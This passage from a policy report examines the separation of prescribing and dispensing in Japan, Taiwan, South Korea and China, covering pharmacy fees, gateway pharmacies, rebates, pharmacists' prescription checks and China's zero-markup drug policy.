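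In all three years, prices were significantly lower in prefectures with more outside dispensing. The number of drugs was not significantly lower in any year, so Yokoi and Tashiro conclude that separation had little influence on it. That conclusion is a bit too strong, because the data neither establish a fall in the number of drugs nor rule one out. In 2014, an outside dispensing rate 10 points higher was associated with prices 2.3% lower and 1.4% fewer drugs. The estimate for the number of drugs is uncertain, but it is more than half as large as the estimate for prices.

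The lower prices may be due more to pharmacists substituting generics than to doctors' restraint. This third study did not adjust for generic use, and Yokoi and Tashiro acknowledge that they could not distinguish substitution by pharmacists from doctors choosing cheaper drugs. The first two studies did adjust for generics and still found a link between separation and lower costs, so substitution probably does not fully explain the link, but the problem with the mix of patients remains.

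A better test would compare clinics that stop dispensing with similar clinics that continue, counting every drug their patients receive, whether from the clinic or a pharmacy. Iizuka's study of generics included clinics that dispensed and clinics that didn't, but it did not measure total drug use, and the clinics had chosen for themselves whether to dispense. Neither that study nor the prefecture studies isolate the effect of separation on the cost or quantity of drugs in Japan.

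### Pharmacy fees against drug savings

Critics in Japan have long complained that separation raised medical spending, because the insurer and the patient now pay a pharmacy as well as a doctor. The fee schedule bears them out on the fees. These are the standard charges, under the 2024 schedule, for a returning patient who receives a 28-day supply of one tablet, leaving out the drug itself and optional extras:

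| Fee (yen) | Clinic dispenses | Pharmacy dispenses |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's prescribing fee | 420 | 600 |
| Clinic's dispensing fee | 110 | none |
| Pharmacy's basic fee | none | 450 |
| Preparing the medicine | none | 240 |
| Checking the prescription and keeping records | none | 500 |
| Advising the patient | none | 450 |
| Total | 530 | 2,240 |

A patient with a 30% copayment pays about 670 yen of this when a pharmacy dispenses the drugs and 160 yen when the clinic does. The clinic's own charges don't fall to offset the pharmacy's, because the higher prescribing fee more than replaces the lost dispensing fee.

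Pharmacies' fees are higher than in this example because many patients take several drugs and pharmacies add supplementary charges. In fiscal 2025, the fees averaged 2,676 yen a prescription, according to the health ministry's pharmacy data, up 16% from 2,301 yen in fiscal 2018. The fiscal 2025 fees totaled 2.37 trillion yen, or 27% of what pharmacies billed.

Separation would need to cut drug costs by roughly 28% to cover the extra fees. Fees on the average outside prescription come to 3,276 yen, including the doctor's 600 yen, which is about 2,750 yen more than the 530 yen at a dispensing clinic. The drugs cost 7,144 yen, so to break even, the same patient's drugs would have to cost about 9,900 yen if the doctor sold them. The 28% figure is somewhat too high, because pharmacies' average fees include home visits and complicated cases that would cost more at a clinic too.

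Even so, 28% is a large saving to expect. In Iizuka's simulation for blood-pressure drugs, removing the entire 1990s margin lowered spending by 21%. In Taiwan, the lasting fall at clinics that lost their margin was around 7–10%. The average margin in Japan is now below 5%, so doctors who dispense have much less reason to overprescribe than they did in 1991, and separation has less waste left to remove. Pharmacies bill at the same list prices as clinics and now collect most of the remaining margin.

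The critics are probably right about the money, then, so the fees have to be justified largely by what pharmacists do for patients, such as catching a prescribing error. Nearly half of the average pharmacy fee, 1,241 yen, is officially for checking, record-keeping and advice. But Urakawa and colleagues, who favour a larger clinical role for pharmacists, write that the basic fees still depend mostly on the volume and complexity of dispensing and the pharmacy's location.

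The 2026 revision, in force since June, did not close the gap. It raised medical fees overall by an average of 3.09% over two years, mainly to cover wages and prices. Several measures, including lower prescribing and dispensing payments now that generics are widespread, were meant to save 0.15%. The Nippon Pharmacy Association, a trade body, surveyed 4,725 pharmacies in July and called the revision harsh overall, but its own figures are milder. The basic fee rose by an average of 6 yen and fell at only 8.6% of pharmacies, while payments for supporting local care and drug supply fell by an average of 48 yen. Nearly all the pharmacies also claimed a new supplement for staff wages.

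## How did drug profits still reach doctors after the pharmacy was separate?

A doctor who has stopped dispensing still chooses the product, which affects its manufacturer's profit, and can influence where the patient takes the prescription, which affects the pharmacist's profit. The manufacturer or the pharmacist may share the gain with the doctor. When a pharmacist does so, it is usually through a gateway pharmacy, a legally separate pharmacy that depends on prescriptions from one nearby clinic or hospital and may be tied to it.

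| Route | Who pays whom | What a regulator can see | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ownership | The pharmacy passes its profit to the doctor who secretly owns it | The registered owner, and where the prescriptions come from | Prescribing more, and choosing drugs with a large margin |
| Rent and set-up payments | The pharmacist pays the clinic's rent or fitting-out costs | Leases and bank transfers, but not cash | Prescribing more, if the payment depends on the number of prescriptions |
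| Steering | The clinic or a hired guide sends patients to one pharmacy, which may pay for them | Guides, shuttle buses, and the pharmacy's share of the clinic's prescriptions | Nothing, unless the pharmacy pays the doctor |
| Rebates | A manufacturer or wholesaler pays the doctor | Company accounts and sudden changes of brand | Prescribing that supplier's products |

Secretly owning a pharmacy undermines a reform most, because it lets the doctor earn everything a dispensing doctor would. Fixed rent from a pharmacy undermines it less, because an extra prescription earns the clinic nothing more during the lease. But a clinic that hopes for a higher rent next time still has a reason to keep prescription numbers up. The profit from secret ownership also depends on local payment rules. South Korean pharmacies have had little lawful margin on insured drugs since 1999, so a doctor who secretly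 owned one would profit mainly from dispensing fees.

### Taiwan's next-door pharmacies

Taiwanese doctors could lawfully keep the drug margin by hiring an on-site pharmacist, but some hid their ownership of a pharmacy behind someone else's name because this was more profitable. To reward clinics for giving up dispensing, the insurer paid them extra for each prescription they released. It also paid outside pharmacists more than on-site ones. Together these payments were worth US$1.50 a prescription, more than a quarter of the consultation fee, according to *Application of Concentration Ratios to Analyze the Phenomenon of "Next-Door" Pharmacy* (Chen, Chou and Hwang, 2006). A doctor who secretly owned the pharmacy downstairs could collect this money as well as the drug margin. At 900 prescriptions a month, the level the insurer used to spot such pharmacies, the extra came to US$1,350, nearly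 three-quarters of a pharmacist's average pay in 2001.

It is unclear whether the reform barred doctors from owning outside pharmacies. Chen, Gertler and Yang write that it did, but Chen, Chou and Hwang write that a pharmacist had to manage each pharmacy but did not have to own it. The insurer's later response fits the second account better, since it withheld fees but did not close any pharmacies.

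No public record showed who really owned a pharmacy, so Chen, Chou and Hwang measured concentration instead. They took all 182 million prescriptions that outside pharmacies filled for the national insurer up to 2004 and calculated for each pharmacy

concentration = prescriptions from its largest source ÷ all prescriptions it dispensed

A pharmacy's score is the share of its prescriptions that come from its main clinic, so a pharmacy that fills 1,000 prescriptions, 990 of them from one clinic, scores 0.99. A clinic's score is the share of its prescriptions that go to the pharmacy that receives most of them. The researchers treated a pair as having a close business relationship if both scores were at least 0.99.

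| Year | Clinics releasing more than 900 prescriptions a month | Those sending at least 99% to one pharmacy | Those whose pharmacy also scored at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 68 | 56 | 29 |
| 2000 | 349 | 287 | 127 |
| 2001 | 444 | 373 | 196 |
| 2002 | 980 | 871 | 597 |
| 2004 | 1,655 | 1,429 | 811 |

The 1,429 clinics in the last row released three-quarters of all the prescriptions that outside pharmacies filled that year. Outside dispensing had grown from 0.2 million prescriptions in 1996 to 59.8 million in 2004, and most of that growth evidently came from patients going from one clinic to one pharmacy. Most of these pharmacies were new. Of the 1,042 busy pharmacies that got at least 99% of their prescriptions from a single source in 2004, only seven had been doing insurance business in 1996.

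Chen, Gertler and Yang cite a much more reassuring estimate by Lee (2007), that only 3.6% of clinics used gateway pharmacies in 2000. Lee's definition was looser, because a pharmacy qualified if 70% of its prescriptions came from one clinic. The two studies differ mainly because of the year. The stricter test also finds few cases in 2000, when the 127 pairs were equivalent to less than 2% of Taiwan's clinics of Western medicine. By 2004 there were 811 pairs, equivalent to about 9% of those clinics, or somewhat less if some of the 811 involved dentists. Hidden ownership therefore probably did little to distort the study by Chen, Gertler and Yang, which ends in 2000, but Lee's figure doesn't show how common gateway pharmacies became afterward.

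The insurer capped total payments to clinics in 2001, and Chen, Chou and Hwang suspect that this gave doctors more reason to look for other income. The timing roughly fits, since the number of pairs tripled in 2002.

### Convenience or collusion?

A high concentration may mean only that patients who feel ill use the pharmacy next door. A village with one clinic and one pharmacy will score close to 1 on both measures without any deal between the two. Pharmacists also choose sites near busy clinics and stock what the doctors there prescribe. A pharmacy a kilometre away has no reason to stock the same products, so a patient who tries it may have to come back.

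Chen, Chou and Hwang acknowledge most of this, yet they conclude that most prescriptions "could be dispensed at only 1 pharmacy". Their claims data can't establish that, because claims record only which pharmacy a patient used and don't show whether another could have filled the prescription.

Still, convenience alone seems unlikely to explain a figure as high as 99%, because more than one in a hundred city patients would probably find a pharmacy near home or work more convenient. The measure can also miss real ties. If three neighbouring doctors jointly own a pharmacy and send it equal numbers of patients, the pharmacy scores only 0.33.

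From January 2006 the insurer acted on the suspicion without trying to prove it. If a busy clinic and its main pharmacy both scored 0.7 or more, it withheld the extra fees unless the managing pharmacist submitted a notarised affidavit of being the sole owner. A clinic could avoid the test by dividing its patients equally between two pharmacies, which would lower its own score to 0.5. The affidavit is probably the stronger part of the rule, because a pharmacist who signs it falsely takes a legal risk, and a doctor whose nominee has sworn to be the sole owner would have trouble claiming the profits in court. The concentration figures stop in 2004, so they can't show whether the rule worked.

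### Pharmacies on hospital land in Japan

In Japan, a row of "gateway pharmacies" often faces a hospital's entrance. Pharmacies may legally open there, but the national insurance rules forbid them to merge their buildings or management with a clinic or hospital, or to pay doctors for sending patients. Doctors also may not direct patients to a particular pharmacy or accept money for doing so.

Japanese officials long interpreted the rule on separate buildings to mean that patients had to step out onto a public road to reach the pharmacy, and some sites had a fence to make sure they did. Since October 2016 the health ministry has let pharmacies open on hospital land, as long as the public can reach them from outside, so a hospital can now be the pharmacy's landlord. A pharmacist will pay more for a site that hundreds of patients pass each day than for an ordinary shop, so the rent can include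 a share of the pharmacy's profit without any secret agreement. A regulator who reads the lease can't easily tell how much of the rent is for floor space. This probably has only a weak effect on prescribing, though, because the rent goes to the hospital and not to its salaried doctors.

The government has responded mainly by cutting fees. Under the schedule in force from June 2024 to May 2026, a pharmacy with a property deal or similar tie to a hospital or clinic received a basic fee of 50 yen, instead of the standard 450, if more than half of its prescriptions came from that institution. A pharmacy without such a tie received 290 yen if it filled more than 2,000 prescriptions a month and over 85% of them came from one institution.

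A loss of 400 yen is more than the drug margin on an average prescription, which was about 343 yen in fiscal 2025. But hospital patients often take expensive drugs, and the same 4.8% margin on drugs costing 20,000 yen is 960 yen, so a pharmacy on hospital land can remain profitable at the lowest fee. The cut also gives patients a small reason to choose the pharmacies that the government wants to discourage, because a patient with a 30% copayment pays 120 yen less there. Few patients have a strong tie to another pharmacy. Urakawa and colleagues put the share who have agreed to have a regular "family pharmacist" at about 2.9%.

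### Payments from pharmacies to clinics in South Korea

South Korea used concentration as a warning sign years before Taiwan's insurer did. In August 2001, after a change in the law that July, the South Korean health ministry announced measures against collusion between clinics and pharmacies. One measure set a standard for how concentrated a clinic's prescriptions could be if the clinic and pharmacy shared an entrance or their owners were relatives. Officials could open a special investigation if a clinic exceeded it. This was a more careful use of the measure than Taiwan's because it required another sign of a tie before anyone came under suspicion. The ministry also told local governments to interpret the limits on pharmacy sites narrowly to protect property rights.

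A pharmacist can also simply pay the doctor, even with no family tie or shared door between them. Asia Economy's *Doctors and Pharmacists Fined 30 Million Won for Exchanging Hospital Interior Costs* describes how clinics asked people planning to open a pharmacy to cover the clinic's rent or fitting-out costs, on the understanding that prescriptions would follow. Since 23 January 2024, anyone who gives, receives or brokers such a payment has faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly US$22,000). Including brokers makes sense because they know about many deals. Punishing the pharmacist as well as the clinic discourages reporting, because a pharmacist who paid under pressure can't report the clinic without admitting an offence.

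Pharmacies can also steer patients without a clinic's involvement. In 2017 nine pharmacists with shops near Asan Medical Center, one of Seoul's largest hospitals, jointly hired guides to approach patients who had not yet chosen a pharmacy. The guides took them by free shuttle to whichever pharmacy was next on a rota, according to 한국법률일보, a Korean legal newspaper. An employee of a pharmacy outside the scheme complained. The trial court found all nine guilty but suspended their fines of 500,000 won each, noting that hospital visitors seemed to complain less after the guides started. An appeal court acquitted them. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and, as Heo reports in *Supreme Court*, held that the practice was illegal solicitation even though the pharmacies had agreed to share the patients.

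The case shows why steering patients to particular pharmacies is a separate problem from overprescribing. Prosecutors charged only pharmacists, and a rota that divides patients among pharmacies gives doctors no reason to prescribe more.

### Rebates and the law against them

A supplier can pay a doctor without involving a pharmacy, and many Korean manufacturers did so after 2000 because doctors still chose the brand. The manufacturer and the doctor both gain from these rebates, and the patient doesn't know about them, so investigators depend on company accounts and insiders willing to talk.

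Until November 2010, the penalties for rebates fell mainly on the companies. Since then, doctors and pharmacists who accept them have also faced prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. The maximum prison sentence was two years at first and has been three since December 2016. The health ministry can also suspend their licences for up to a year.

The government has also penalised the drugs themselves. From 2009 it could cut the insured price of a drug that a company had promoted with rebates. In 2014 it switched to suspending insurance coverage, which hurt patients who were already taking the drug. In 2018 it went back to price cuts for first and second offences.

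Companies are still allowed to support doctors in some ways, such as sponsoring academic conferences, but the code of practice of the Korean drug industry's trade association, KPBMA (2022), does not count events that a company hosts directly as academic conferences. Companies can also hire outside sales agencies to do their marketing. These agencies earn a commission on sales and may pass some of it to doctors. Since October 2024 they have had to register with the authorities.

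There is little evidence that any of this changed prescribing. Counting prosecutions doesn't help, because a rise could mean more rebates or better detection. Fewer rebates might not reduce the drug bill either, because doctors may stay with a brand out of habit and companies may spend the money on more sales visits. To find out, researchers would have to track the brands that doctors prescribed before and after a prosecution, and compare them with those prescribed by similar doctors who had taken no money. In Taiwan, they could compare clinics just above and just below the 70% line, before and after 2006.

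### When a telemedicine platform is also the wholesaler

The most recent Korean dispute concerns Doctor Now, a company that neither prescribes nor dispenses. Its app lets patients consult a doctor remotely and then find a pharmacy. In May 2022 it launched a service that let patients pick a prescription drug from a list, and a doctor then phoned within ten minutes to prescribe it. The company suspended the service in June after medical organisations complained. According to Asia Economy's *Remote Medical App "Prescription of Desired Medicine" May Violate Law*, the health ministry objected that the doctor was not really choosing the medicine, and that the list might break the ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public.

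In February 2024 Doctor Now set up a drug wholesaler, which it later absorbed. IB Tomato (2026), a Korean business news service, reports that the app marked a pharmacy as "dispensing assured" only if it had bought a package of 29 drugs from the company for about 1 million won. A patient who wants to avoid a wasted trip will choose a pharmacy with that label. The pharmacy thus bought stock from the platform and received patients in return, much as other pharmacists had paid a clinic's rent.

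Between March and October 2025, drugs that insurance does not cover, such as treatments for hair loss, obesity and acne, made up 77% of the items the wholesaler supplied and over 95% of the value. The rule limiting repayment to the actual purchase price applies to insured drugs, so sellers can still earn an ordinary trading profit on uninsured ones.

The ministry wanted to ban platforms from wholesaling drugs. In *Allowing drug wholesaling via platform creates conflicts of interest* (Lee, 2025), Kang Joon-hyuk, the ministry's head of pharmaceutical policy, compared the practice to a public official buying shares in an industry they oversee. Doctors and pharmacists may not run wholesalers, and Kang argued that a platform has as much influence over which drugs patients get. Doctor Now replied that it was saving patients from having to search from pharmacy to pharmacy. Kang pointed out that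 it handled only about 90 of the roughly 30,000 drugs on the Korean market, and said that pharmacies could solve the problem by sharing their stock information through the apps.

The company's choice to stock 90 products is good evidence that it had particular products to promote. It is weaker evidence against the company's claim to be helping patients, because stocking those products could save many of them from having to search if most app users want one of a few dozen drugs for hair loss or acne. Kang's warning that the arrangement could distort prescribing was a prediction rather than a measured effect.

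Two parliamentary committees approved the bill in 2025, but it stalled for months. Lee (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Act prohibiting non-face-to-face wholesaling*, attributes the delay to some lawmakers and the ministry for small businesses and startups. Venture companies complained that the bill would outlaw a business that had been legal when it started, according to Asia Economy's *Second Tada Ban Act"... Venture Industry Strongly Opposes Pharmaceutical Affairs Act Amendment*. The Korea Startup Forum, an industry group, argued that the government should police harmful conduct directly instead of banning the whole business. Under that approach, officials would have had to detect favouritism in the app's rankings and in doctors' choices. It is easier for anyone to check who holds a wholesaler's licence.

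The National Assembly passed the bill on 20 August 2026 by 95 votes to 34, with 49 abstentions, ZDNet Korea reported. From 16 September 2027 a telemedicine platform may not hold a wholesaler's licence. A wholesaler with close ties to a platform may not sell to that platform's partner pharmacies either, even through another wholesaler. The arrangement remains lawful until then, but Doctor Now already appears to be winding it down. In September 2026 it urged pharmacies to order weight-loss and other drugs, and offered one dose of the weight-loss drug Mounjaro at 4.2% below the usual wholesale price. Draft rules published in October would also stop doctors from prescribing weight-loss drugs by telemedicine.

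Kang's alternative is partly in place. In May 2026 the government agreed to tell platforms which pharmacies had bought or dispensed a given drug in the past month or two. These records are only a rough guide to current stock, and the platforms want them updated daily instead of weekly.

The new law leaves other ways for platforms to receive money from pharmacies and drug companies. An early draft would have banned pharmacies from giving platforms financial benefits in return for patients, but the National Assembly's health committee dropped the clause because such payments were hard to distinguish from legitimate fees. Prescription data may be even more valuable. According to IB Tomato, no provision directly limits a platform's commercial use of these data or its partnerships with drug companies. Pharmacists fear that platforms will sell prescription information to manufacturers, as a sales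 agency might, or use it to decide which pharmacies and products to show first. Their association wants the government to build a public system for sending electronic prescriptions, so that private companies do not accumulate the data.

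## Does a separate pharmacist catch errors, and what does the extra step cost patients?

Separation also has a purpose unrelated to profit. When an outside pharmacy fills a prescription, a second trained person reads it before the patient takes anything. In Japan, the case for separation now depends heavily on how valuable this second reading is.

### How the check works

The pharmacist starts from the prescription, which in Japan gives the drugs, doses and number of days but normally no diagnosis. The pharmacist compares it with the pharmacy's own record of the patient and with the patient's medicine notebook, which lists what other pharmacies have supplied, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs and leftover tablets. If anything looks wrong, the pharmacist contacts the doctor.

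Under Japan's *Pharmacists Act* (1960; Japanese Law Translation), a pharmacist must have the prescriber resolve any unclear point before filling a prescription, and needs the prescriber's agreement to change the medicine. The pharmacist also may not turn a patient away without a justifiable reason. The Act provides no way to settle the dispute if the doctor insists on a dose that the pharmacist still thinks is dangerous. The danger would presumably count as a justifiable reason to refuse, but the patient would then leave without any medicine.

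About a third of pharmacies have agreed on a protocol for handling queries with at least one hospital or clinic, which can let them make routine changes without calling each time. The Act also lets doctors dispense their own prescriptions to patients who ask, and no pharmacist checks those prescriptions unless the clinic employs one.

### What Japanese pharmacists query

The most recent national figures come from *2023年度全国薬局連携調査 報告書（最終版）* (鹿村, 2025), a survey for the Japan Pharmaceutical Association. In one week of June 2023, 433 pharmacies received 143,701 prescriptions and queried 2,907 of them, or 2.0%. They made 2,910 queries that were not purely clerical, and the doctor changed the prescription in 83.8% of cases, or about one change for every 59 prescriptions received.

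| Reason for the query | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Patient still has medicine left over | 12.6% |
| Instructions for taking an oral medicine | 11.3% |
| Something missing from the prescription | 10.2% |
| Pharmacy cannot obtain the drug | 9.7% |
| Dose too high or too low | 9.6% |
| Patient needs a form that is easier to take or use | 8.4% |
| Same type of drug prescribed twice | 5.9% |
| Interactions, allergies, side effects and other reasons to avoid a drug | 3.3% |

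Few of these queries concern the dangerous mistakes people usually have in mind when defending the check. Many are still useful, and pharmacists would not have raised them from the prescription alone. Pharmacists traced a third of their doubts to a conversation with the patient or family, and another 13% to the pharmacy's records or the patient's notebook.

Only 7% of the invited pharmacies completed the survey, and those that take queries seriously were probably more willing to do so, so the true national rate may be lower. The rate also varies with the type of patient. In *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists*, pharmacists queried 5.5% of 184,688 hospital prescriptions. Of the 384 queries about cancer tablets, 77% led to a change, including all 19 that the researchers rated extremely significant.

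The share of prescriptions that pharmacists query has fallen from a peak of 3.3% in 2005. At least since 2015, the fall mostly reflects fewer clerical queries rather than less careful checking. In 鹿村's 2015 survey, 22% of queries were clerical, compared with 5% in 2023. Excluding clerical queries, pharmacists made 2.1 queries per 100 prescriptions in 2015 and 2.0 in 2023, and the number that led to a change rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7.

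A rise in pharmacists' queries to doctors can also mislead. *疑義照会事例の変遷と傾向* (新坂, 2025) found that queries at 12 pharmacies in and around Tokyo nearly doubled, from 773 in spring 2016 to 1,520 in spring 2024. But 49% of the later queries were about drugs that were out of stock, compared with 0.5% of the earlier ones. The number of other queries barely changed, at about 770. Stock queries are extra work created by separation, because a doctor who dispenses knows what is on the shelf.

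### What the corrections are worth

The changes save little money. 鹿村 puts the average saving at 601 yen of drugs per query, excluding cases in which the doctor had left something out. He puts the national total at 8.7 billion yen a year, which is about 11 yen per prescription when spread over all prescriptions. The survey's stated margin of error is wide enough to include an increase in costs, but its standard deviation implies a much narrower range of roughly 390 to 810 yen per query.

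More importantly, pharmacists in the survey judged that 122 of their queries had prevented a serious side effect, most often liver damage, a stomach ulcer or dangerously low blood sugar. That is about one in 1,200 prescriptions. Treating all 122 patients in hospital would have cost 28 million yen, or 197 yen per prescription filled. The survey's lower estimate, 13 yen, is based on only 6.7% of them becoming seriously ill. But that percentage comes from a 1998 study of how often hospital patients suffer serious drug reactions, not how often uncorrected prescriptions cause serious harm.

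Even on the higher figure, the check saves much less than it costs. That figure and the saving on drugs add up to about 208 yen, a sixth of the 1,241 yen that pharmacies now charge on an average prescription for checking, record-keeping and advice. But a hospital bill is a poor measure of what a patient gains by not having liver damage, and advice has value of its own.

A count of corrections also doesn't show what would have happened without an independent pharmacy. Some patients would have noticed the mistake themselves, and a pharmacist employed by the clinic could have caught it too. In Taiwan, requiring patients to use an outside pharmacy made no clear difference to their health.

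### What limits the check

Pharmacists can only check a prescription against the information they have. In late 2014, Chiba University Hospital began printing patients' laboratory results on outpatient prescriptions. According to *Usability assessment of drug-linking laboratory data listed on prescriptions for outpatients*, pharmacies had made four queries related to test results in the previous year, all because they had found out that a patient was on dialysis. In the first year of the new prescriptions, they made 643, and doctors changed the prescription in 132 cases, up from 2 the year before.

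There was no comparison hospital, but a jump that large is hard to explain otherwise. The extra information also produced many more false alarms. Over four years, only a quarter of these queries led to a change, compared with more than four-fifths in the national survey.

Pharmacists also often see only part of what a patient takes. Someone who uses the pharmacy beside each clinic leaves an incomplete record at every one. *The Prevalence of Duplicate Prescription of Oral Antibiotic Drugs in Outpatient Care* (Fujimoto and Tanihara, 2024) found that 18.6% of patients on antibiotics in October 2014 had prescriptions from more than one clinic or hospital that month. Not all of these were errors, since some patients had good reason, such as a change of drug after a test result, but a pharmacist relying on one pharmacy's records could misjudge any of them. Japan's online insurance check can now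 show pharmacists what others have prescribed, but it prompted only four queries in the 2023 survey.

Pharmacists may also notice a problem and let it pass. *Survey of potentially inappropriate prescriptions for common cold symptoms in Japan* reports that they readily ask about safety and dosage but often stay silent when they only suspect that a prescription is inappropriate. Some doctors find frequent queries a nuisance, and pharmacists want to stay on good terms with them. Urakawa and colleagues cite a survey in which pharmacists prompted a doctor to stop a drug in only 0.08% of eligible cases. The pharmacist's check therefore catches mistakes much better than overprescribing, and it is a poor substitute for removing the doctor's profit on drugs.

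The evidence is mixed on whether gateway pharmacies, which have the most to lose by annoying the doctor, query fewer prescriptions. In the 2023 survey, pharmacies with property ties to a hospital or clinic, which are paid a special low fee, queried 1.3% of prescriptions, compared with 1.9% for other pharmacies. The 1.3% figure comes from about six pharmacies, too few to show whether the difference is real.

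Akaba, Narahara and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Characteristics of Pharmacies and Pharmacists Regarding Prescription Inquiries*, found the opposite in a survey of 2,117 pharmacies. Pharmacies that got more than 70% of their prescriptions from one source made more queries, as did pharmacists who worked with that source's doctors every day. Busy pharmacies fill more prescriptions and so make more queries, which may explain part of this result. Pharmacists also find it easier to phone a doctor they know, so a close relationship could encourage small queries while discouraging awkward ones.

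Pharmacists paid mainly by volume have little reason to spend time on a doubtful prescription. In Japan in 2015, a pharmacy could claim 200 yen if a query about duplicate or interacting drugs led to a change, and 100 yen if it did not. Pharmacies claimed the 200 yen for only 11% of all the prescription changes they obtained. Japan also has no recognised pharmacy technicians, so pharmacists often count tablets themselves, which leaves them less time to query prescriptions.

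### Do family pharmacists check more carefully?

Since 2016 Japan has paid extra when a patient registers with one "family pharmacist", who must track every drug the patient takes and every clinic the patient visits. Nishikawa, Sakata and colleagues (2023), in *Dispensing by Family Pharmacists as a Potential Factor in Pharmacist-initiated Prescription Change*, tested whether family pharmacists get more prescriptions corrected. They studied 333,503 pharmacy visits by people aged 65 and over in Tsukuba, a city near Tokyo, in the year from April 2018. They counted a correction when the pharmacy claimed the fee for preventing duplicate or interacting drugs.

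Pharmacies claimed the fee for getting a prescription changed at 1.91% of visits to family pharmacists and 1.08% of other visits. Much of the gap arises because patients with a family pharmacist were older and took more drugs. After adjustment for age, number of drugs, sex and type of pharmacy, family pharmacists were 1.37 times as likely to obtain a change, or roughly one more change per 250 visits.

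The study could not adjust for patients' illnesses, and family pharmacists may just be better at claiming fees. If pharmacies still claimed as rarely as in 2015, different billing habits could explain the whole gap. The results are also mixed on whether relying on one hospital or clinic affects how often a pharmacy records a change. Fairly large pharmacies that relied on one source were about a quarter as likely to record a change as small pharmacies with many sources, but the largest pharmacies that relied on one source had the highest rate, at 1.4%.

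Urakawa and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with heart, circulatory or hormonal conditions had about a 9% lower risk of death if they had a family pharmacist. One more correction in every 250 visits could hardly account for so large a difference. Patients who register with a pharmacist probably look after their health in other ways too.

### Automatic alerts in South Korea

In South Korea, software does part of the checking. Since 2010, a national drug utilization review system has compared each new prescription with the patient's other drugs, whoever prescribed them. *Suggestion of a simpler and faster influenza-like illness surveillance system* describes two checks. The first happens when the doctor prescribes. Any warning appears on the doctor's screen within half a second, and the doctor either changes the prescription or records a reason for keeping it. The system checks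 again at the pharmacy, where a warning prompts the pharmacist to contact the doctor.

Some warnings are much easier to dismiss than others. A doctor who prescribes a forbidden drug combination, or a drug unsuitable for the patient's age or pregnancy, must type in a reason or lose part of the fee, according to *Effect of providing drug utilization review information on tricyclic antidepressant prescription*. One click dismisses a warning about duplicates, wrong doses or drugs that are risky for older people.

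Doctors changed the prescription after 37.9% of alerts about incompatible drugs in 2011–12, according to a figure cited in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* that apparently comes from the Korean system. The rate for all warnings is probably much lower, since doctors can get past most types with a click. *Korea’s Prescription Monopoly Faces Its Data Reckoning*, an online commentary, puts it below 7%, but this is a weak source and the number is only a rough indication.

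Too many warnings seem to make people ignore them. *Physicians' and pharmacists' perceptions on real time drug utilization review system*, a national survey, found that the odds of following alerts about incompatible drugs were about one-seventh as high among respondents who saw them often as among those who did not. Doctors' odds of changing the prescription were about eight times those of pharmacists, which is unsurprising because a pharmacist has to persuade the prescriber first.

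The system's warnings have a small effect on prescribing. *Patient- and Prescriber-Related Factors Associated with Potentially Inappropriate Medications and Drug–Drug Interactions* reports that the share of older people taking certain risky sedatives and antidepressants fell immediately by 0.49% after the system began warning about them in October 2015. Doctors started fewer older patients on these drugs but did not take significantly more off them. A review of 31 Korean evaluations, *의약품안전사용서비스(Drug Utilization Review, DUR) 평가연구에 대한 체계적 문헌고찰* (김, 홍 and colleagues, 2022), counted 21 favourable conclusions and 15 unfavourable ones.

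The first warning reaches the doctor before any pharmacist is involved, so this part of the check would work just as well in a clinic that dispensed its own drugs. But the software doesn't replace a conversation with the patient, and it can't detect leftover tablets, the most common reason for a pharmacist's query in Japan. Korean pharmacists also have less information than the system. *Resolving patient data transparency* (Jung, 2025) reports that they had no real-time access to patients' medication histories, and that pharmacists in one programme for people taking many drugs were to get it from March 2026.

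### A second stop for the patient

In return for these gains, patients have to make another stop, wait again and pay a second set of fees. For a simple 28-day prescription in Japan, a patient with a 30% copayment pays about 510 yen more in fees at a pharmacy than at a dispensing clinic. Japan's Cabinet Office held a public debate on the inconvenience and cost of separation in March 2015. In a January 2016 report on the 2015 survey, 鹿村 responded that the system puts safety ahead of convenience.

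Good measurements of the added travel and waiting are scarce. Pharmacists get one in 59 prescriptions changed, so if the second stop takes 20 minutes, patients together spend roughly 20 hours for each change and nearly 400 hours for each serious side effect that pharmacists believe they prevented. The extra stop may be worthwhile for an older patient on eight drugs, but it isn't for a healthy adult with a cold, who goes through the same procedure.

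The extra trip to a pharmacy is longest in the countryside. Taiwan and South Korea have exemptions for remote places that can spare patients the trip, but these also remove one of the two checks. Taiwan's exemption removes the pharmacist's check, while South Korea's can remove the doctor's, because pharmacists in exempt areas may supply drugs without a prescription.

More than 90% of the rural Japanese clinics and hospitals that are allowed to dispense drugs have no pharmacist, according to Miyata and colleagues. Patients there save a trip to the pharmacy but get no second check of their prescriptions and have fewer drugs to choose from. Of nine staff at the two remote clinics in the drone trial, six reported drug shortages and three reported medication incidents.

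Japan has allowed pharmacists to advise patients by video since 2020, so patients can consult a separate pharmacist without a second trip. But posting the medicine costs about 600 yen and takes at least until the next day, which is fine for blood-pressure tablets but not for an antibiotic. Delivery by drone was quicker, but most patients still waited more than an hour.

Over 80% of the 62 patients were satisfied with the video advice. They had each received 2,000 yen for taking part, and the 24 whom project staff interviewed in person gave more favourable answers than those who filled in the form themselves. Even so, eight of the 62 said they would rather collect their medicine at the clinic.

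## Can the profit be removed without splitting the roles?

South Korea and Japan both cut doctors' lawful profit on drugs, but South Korea separated prescribing from dispensing a few months later, and Japan raised its prescribing fee over the same decades. Neither case clearly shows what happens when a government removes the profit but lets doctors keep selling drugs. China is a better test because, from 2009, it banned the markup that had tempted the doctors in Lu's Beijing experiment but let hospitals keep their pharmacies. If the ban alone stopped overprescribing, the harm came from how doctors and hospitals earned their money, not from one party doing both jobs.

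### China's ban on the markup

Under the zero-markup policy, hospitals had to sell drugs at cost instead of adding up to 15%. The government started with village clinics and township health centres, extended the rule to county hospitals from 2012 and covered all public hospitals by 2017.

*Physician-Induced Demand* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) uses the delay between removing the markup at small hospitals and removing it at larger ones. In one western county of 422,000 people, 18 township health centres lost their markup in October 2010, while 13 county hospitals kept theirs until October 2013. The study covers 82,356 inpatient stays.

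| Average bill per stay (yuan) | Before October 2010 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Township centres, drugs | 582 | 419 | −28% |
| Township centres, everything else | 457 | 687 | +50% |
| County hospitals, drugs | 1,058 | 1,169 | +10% |
| County hospitals, everything else | 1,753 | 2,123 | +21% |

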